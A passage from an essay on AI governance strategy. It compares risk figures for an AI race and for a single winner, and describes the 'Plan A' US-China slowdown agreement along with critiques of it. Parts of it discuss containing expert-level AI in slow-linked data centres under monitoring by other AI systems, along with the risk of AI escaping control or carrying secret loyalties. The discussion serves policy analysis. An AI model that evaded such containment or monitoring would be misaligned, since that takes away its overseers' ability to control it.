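| Change to the example | Risk with the race | Risk with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 27% |
| Each of the winner's three risks is 8% | 23% | 22% |
| There are seven projects in the race | 30% | 27% |
| The five projects share one flaw and fail together | 5% | 27% |
| The race also has a 5% risk of war and a 5% risk of tyranny | 30% | 27% |
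| A century follows with a yearly risk of 0.5% after the race and 0.1% after a win | 53% | 34% |
| A century follows with a yearly risk of 0.5% in both cases | 53% | 56% |

The version in which the race also brings war and tyranny seems more realistic than the original, because rival projects can cause both without any of them gaining a decisive advantage. The last two rows show why Thorstad's condition matters. The winner does much better over a century if it lowers the yearly risk and keeps it low, but the gamble it took brings no benefit if the yearly risk stays where it was.

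The winner's risks are also hard to reduce together. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, learning that AI is easy to control could make catastrophic misuse more likely. An obedient AI is safer when the people controlling it have good intentions, but a dictator would also want one. In the example, if better alignment cut the risk of losing control from 10 percent to 2 percent but raised the risk of tyranny to 18 percent, the total would still be about 28 percent.

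Adding up the probabilities treats all the harms as equally bad, but they aren't. Human extinction would be permanent. A war might kill hundreds of millions of people, but the survivors could rebuild, though they might also restart the AI race. A tyranny might fall, unless AI let its rulers lock in their goals permanently. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100, lasting tyranny as 50 and war as 20, and that losing control means extinction. The expected loss is then about 15 under the winner. In the race, it is about 23 if every catastrophe the race causes means extinction, but only about 11 if those catastrophes are on average half as bad as extinction. So someone who accepts all the probabilities could still judge either option safer, depending on how bad they think each outcome is.

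Governments may also weigh the harms differently from their citizens. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance the AI will escape control and threaten everyone's survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building the AI looks like the lesser risk. If it instead considers domination a third as bad, and thinks China would have the same 10 percent chance of losing control, the expected harm from holding back is equivalent to an 8 percent chance of extinction, so building the AI is the worse choice.

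### A slowdown without a winner

Countries could also agree to slow down instead of racing until one wins. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues set out a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence together. They wrote it as a year-by-year story that starts from the present. In the story, the two governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

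The American government could instead race at full speed, which the team calls Plan D. Plan C is to slow down by a few months, but by no more than the American lead over China. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from stricter chip controls to sabotage and missile strikes, so it comes closest to using a halting advantage. Plan S is to shut down the development of more advanced AI. The team recommends Plan A, the agreement with China.

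Under Plan A, the two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. New chips go to data centres that both countries can inspect. Centres that only run finished models for customers have connections too slow for efficient training. All research and training take place in other centres, which publish what they do.

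Kokotajlo gave Lawfare several reasons for publishing everything. Each country could see whether the other was following the rules. Scientists everywhere could study how training made a system misbehave, and outsiders could notice a secret loyalty or a regulator treating one company unfairly. Companies in other countries could also catch up, so no single government could take control of all the most advanced AI by nationalising its own companies.

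MIRI's draft agreement bans large training runs, but Plan A lets AI keep improving under supervision. Under the plan, the governments pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Developers keep these systems in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Billions of the contained systems work on alignment. When people are confident that alignment has been solved, they give aligned AI control over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy.

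Even during this slowdown, the economy would double roughly once a year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work, according to the podcast summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These forecasts depend on AI and robots being able to replace people at almost everything.

### How slow is too slow?

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. The agreement might collapse, as other arms-control treaties have. A country might use the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed to build a dangerous system, a project the team thinks would take more than a decade. Cheaper computing would eventually let many more people try. Delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might prevent, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

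A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, compares the background risk from other dangers while waiting with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background risk. Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk, which falls by about a tenth of its value each year, while the background risk is 0.5 percent a year. It is then best to launch after about 14 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 5 percent. The total risk, including the risk from waiting, is about 11 percent, compared with 20 percent for launching immediately.

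Bostrom's own calculations support much shorter delays, because he counts the years of life that existing people would gain. If people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend this to 1,400, launching it immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. When waiting makes AI safer, a delay is often best in his models, but usually one of less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

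Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of these calculations. Someone who gives future generations much weight would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in extinction risk. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, a concern Plan A's critics share.

### What if the agreement breaks down?

Davidson's main objection, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that the agreement would build up computing power for a faster race, because governments would hold back software while companies kept building data centres. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power as at the start, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. Davidson cites the team's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033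 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate of about three times faster, which would still shorten a year to less than five days by 2040.

A country that broke the agreement could also use every dangerous method that researchers had published and governments had banned. If it succeeded in secret, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage within a week. Others who feared this would have a reason to break the agreement first.

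The plan's solution is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could disable the other's new data centres with built-in switches. The United States would put its centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so each could easily attack the other's if the switches failed. If the agreement collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had built since it began, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

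Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, China would have to destroy American data centres after a violation, knowing that it would then lose its own. The fear of retaliation that restrains nuclear powers could therefore stop it from acting. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack without human approval. But governments could trust such systems only if they had already solved much of the alignment problem.

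Davidson would therefore start the other way round, by freezing the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less computing power to speed up AI development if the agreement failed. However, software is easier to steal and hide than a data centre, and the reasoning of small, efficient models may be harder to understand than that of large ones. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. He prefers to begin with software because governments could add data centres later, but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

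The danger of a breakdown matters because the plan's supporters think one is quite likely. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone from the Plan A project estimates about a 50 percent chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040. The commenter also estimates about a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts without being discovered.

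Suppose the race carries a 23 percent risk, an agreement that holds would cut this to 5 percent, and there is an even chance that it holds. If a breakdown restored the old race, the average risk would be 14 percent, well below the illustrative totals for both the race and the winner. The agreement would stop being worthwhile only if a breakdown raised the risk above 41 percent. If the original race carried a risk of only 10 percent, a breakdown that raised it to 15 percent would cancel the benefit. Davidson makes the same general point that the more dangerous someone thinks the present course is, the less the added danger from a failed agreement matters.

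### Who would settle disputes?

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how governments would watch and threaten each other but not how they would reach decisions. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way to let AI keep learning while people use it. American experts think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. An agreement is supposed to provide a better way to settle such disputes, and neither country may want to expose its economy to the other without a better way to settle them. A reply from the project's side says that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invites critics to propose a better one.

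Another objection in the critique is that China may not want the agreement. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up, they may see no reason to accept such intrusive inspections. The reply concedes this but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind usually gains more from one.

Privacy is another problem. If most work runs through AI, anyone who can read people's requests can watch nearly everything. The plan would set aside some computing for customers whose requests nobody keeps, but the critique compares the proposed limits and finds that a million times as much computing would have no such protection. The project's side replies that surveillance would probably be worse if a few companies or one government controlled AI, and that the plan would still work with much more private computing. The comparison is a fair point against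 a winner, because even fewer outsiders could object to what it did. But the governments in the agreement could still keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules.

Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan, but he thinks people should work on it seriously. One difficulty he acknowledges is that alignment has to be hard enough to make the plan necessary but easy enough for researchers to solve before the agreement breaks down.

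### Is a balance of power safer?

Plan A aims partly to keep several powers strong enough to check each other. Kokotajlo wants leading AI companies in many countries, because the leaders of a single dominant project could ignore everyone else. If one of ten companies trained its chatbot to favour a political party, customers could leave and the other nine companies' systems could help expose the bias. A balance of power would also avoid the bad singleton that Bostrom worries about, which would have no outsiders to correct it.

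But a balance of power does less to prevent accidents than to restrain people who want to dominate. If spreading the technology increased the number of projects from five to ten, and each kept its independent 5 percent risk, the total risk would rise from 23 to 40 percent. To keep the total at about 23 percent, each project would have to halve its own risk. Open research might achieve that by helping every developer find mistakes, but it would also help anyone who wanted to ignore the rules. If advanced AI is one of Bostrom's black balls, any of the ten well-matched owners could use it badly.

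A balance also becomes harder to maintain as more countries join it. In Davidson's example, Europe catches up with the United States and China. It would have to put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither could destroy all of Europe's computing power alone. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European violation, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

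The balanced powers might also agree among themselves to exclude everyone else. One commenter on the critique of Plan A argues that any group of governments and companies able to carry out the plan would benefit more from a version that kept the power in its own hands. The commenter thinks only a complete shutdown avoids this problem. Voters could insist on sharing the power, but only if they understood what their governments were doing, and citizens of authoritarian countries would have no vote.

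How much protection a balance of power provides therefore depends on how hard AI is to control. If it is fairly easy, the main danger is how its owners use it, and several owners who can check each other are safer than one. If it is very hard, each additional owner adds another chance of disaster, and the powers would need to restrain their own projects as well as each other's. Kokotajlo wants them to do both, but Lawfare's interviewer put his estimate of the chance that the United States would choose Plan A at only 18 percent. That was up from 15 percent before the attack on Hugging Face, while his estimate for a race at full speed had fallen from 30 to 20 percent.
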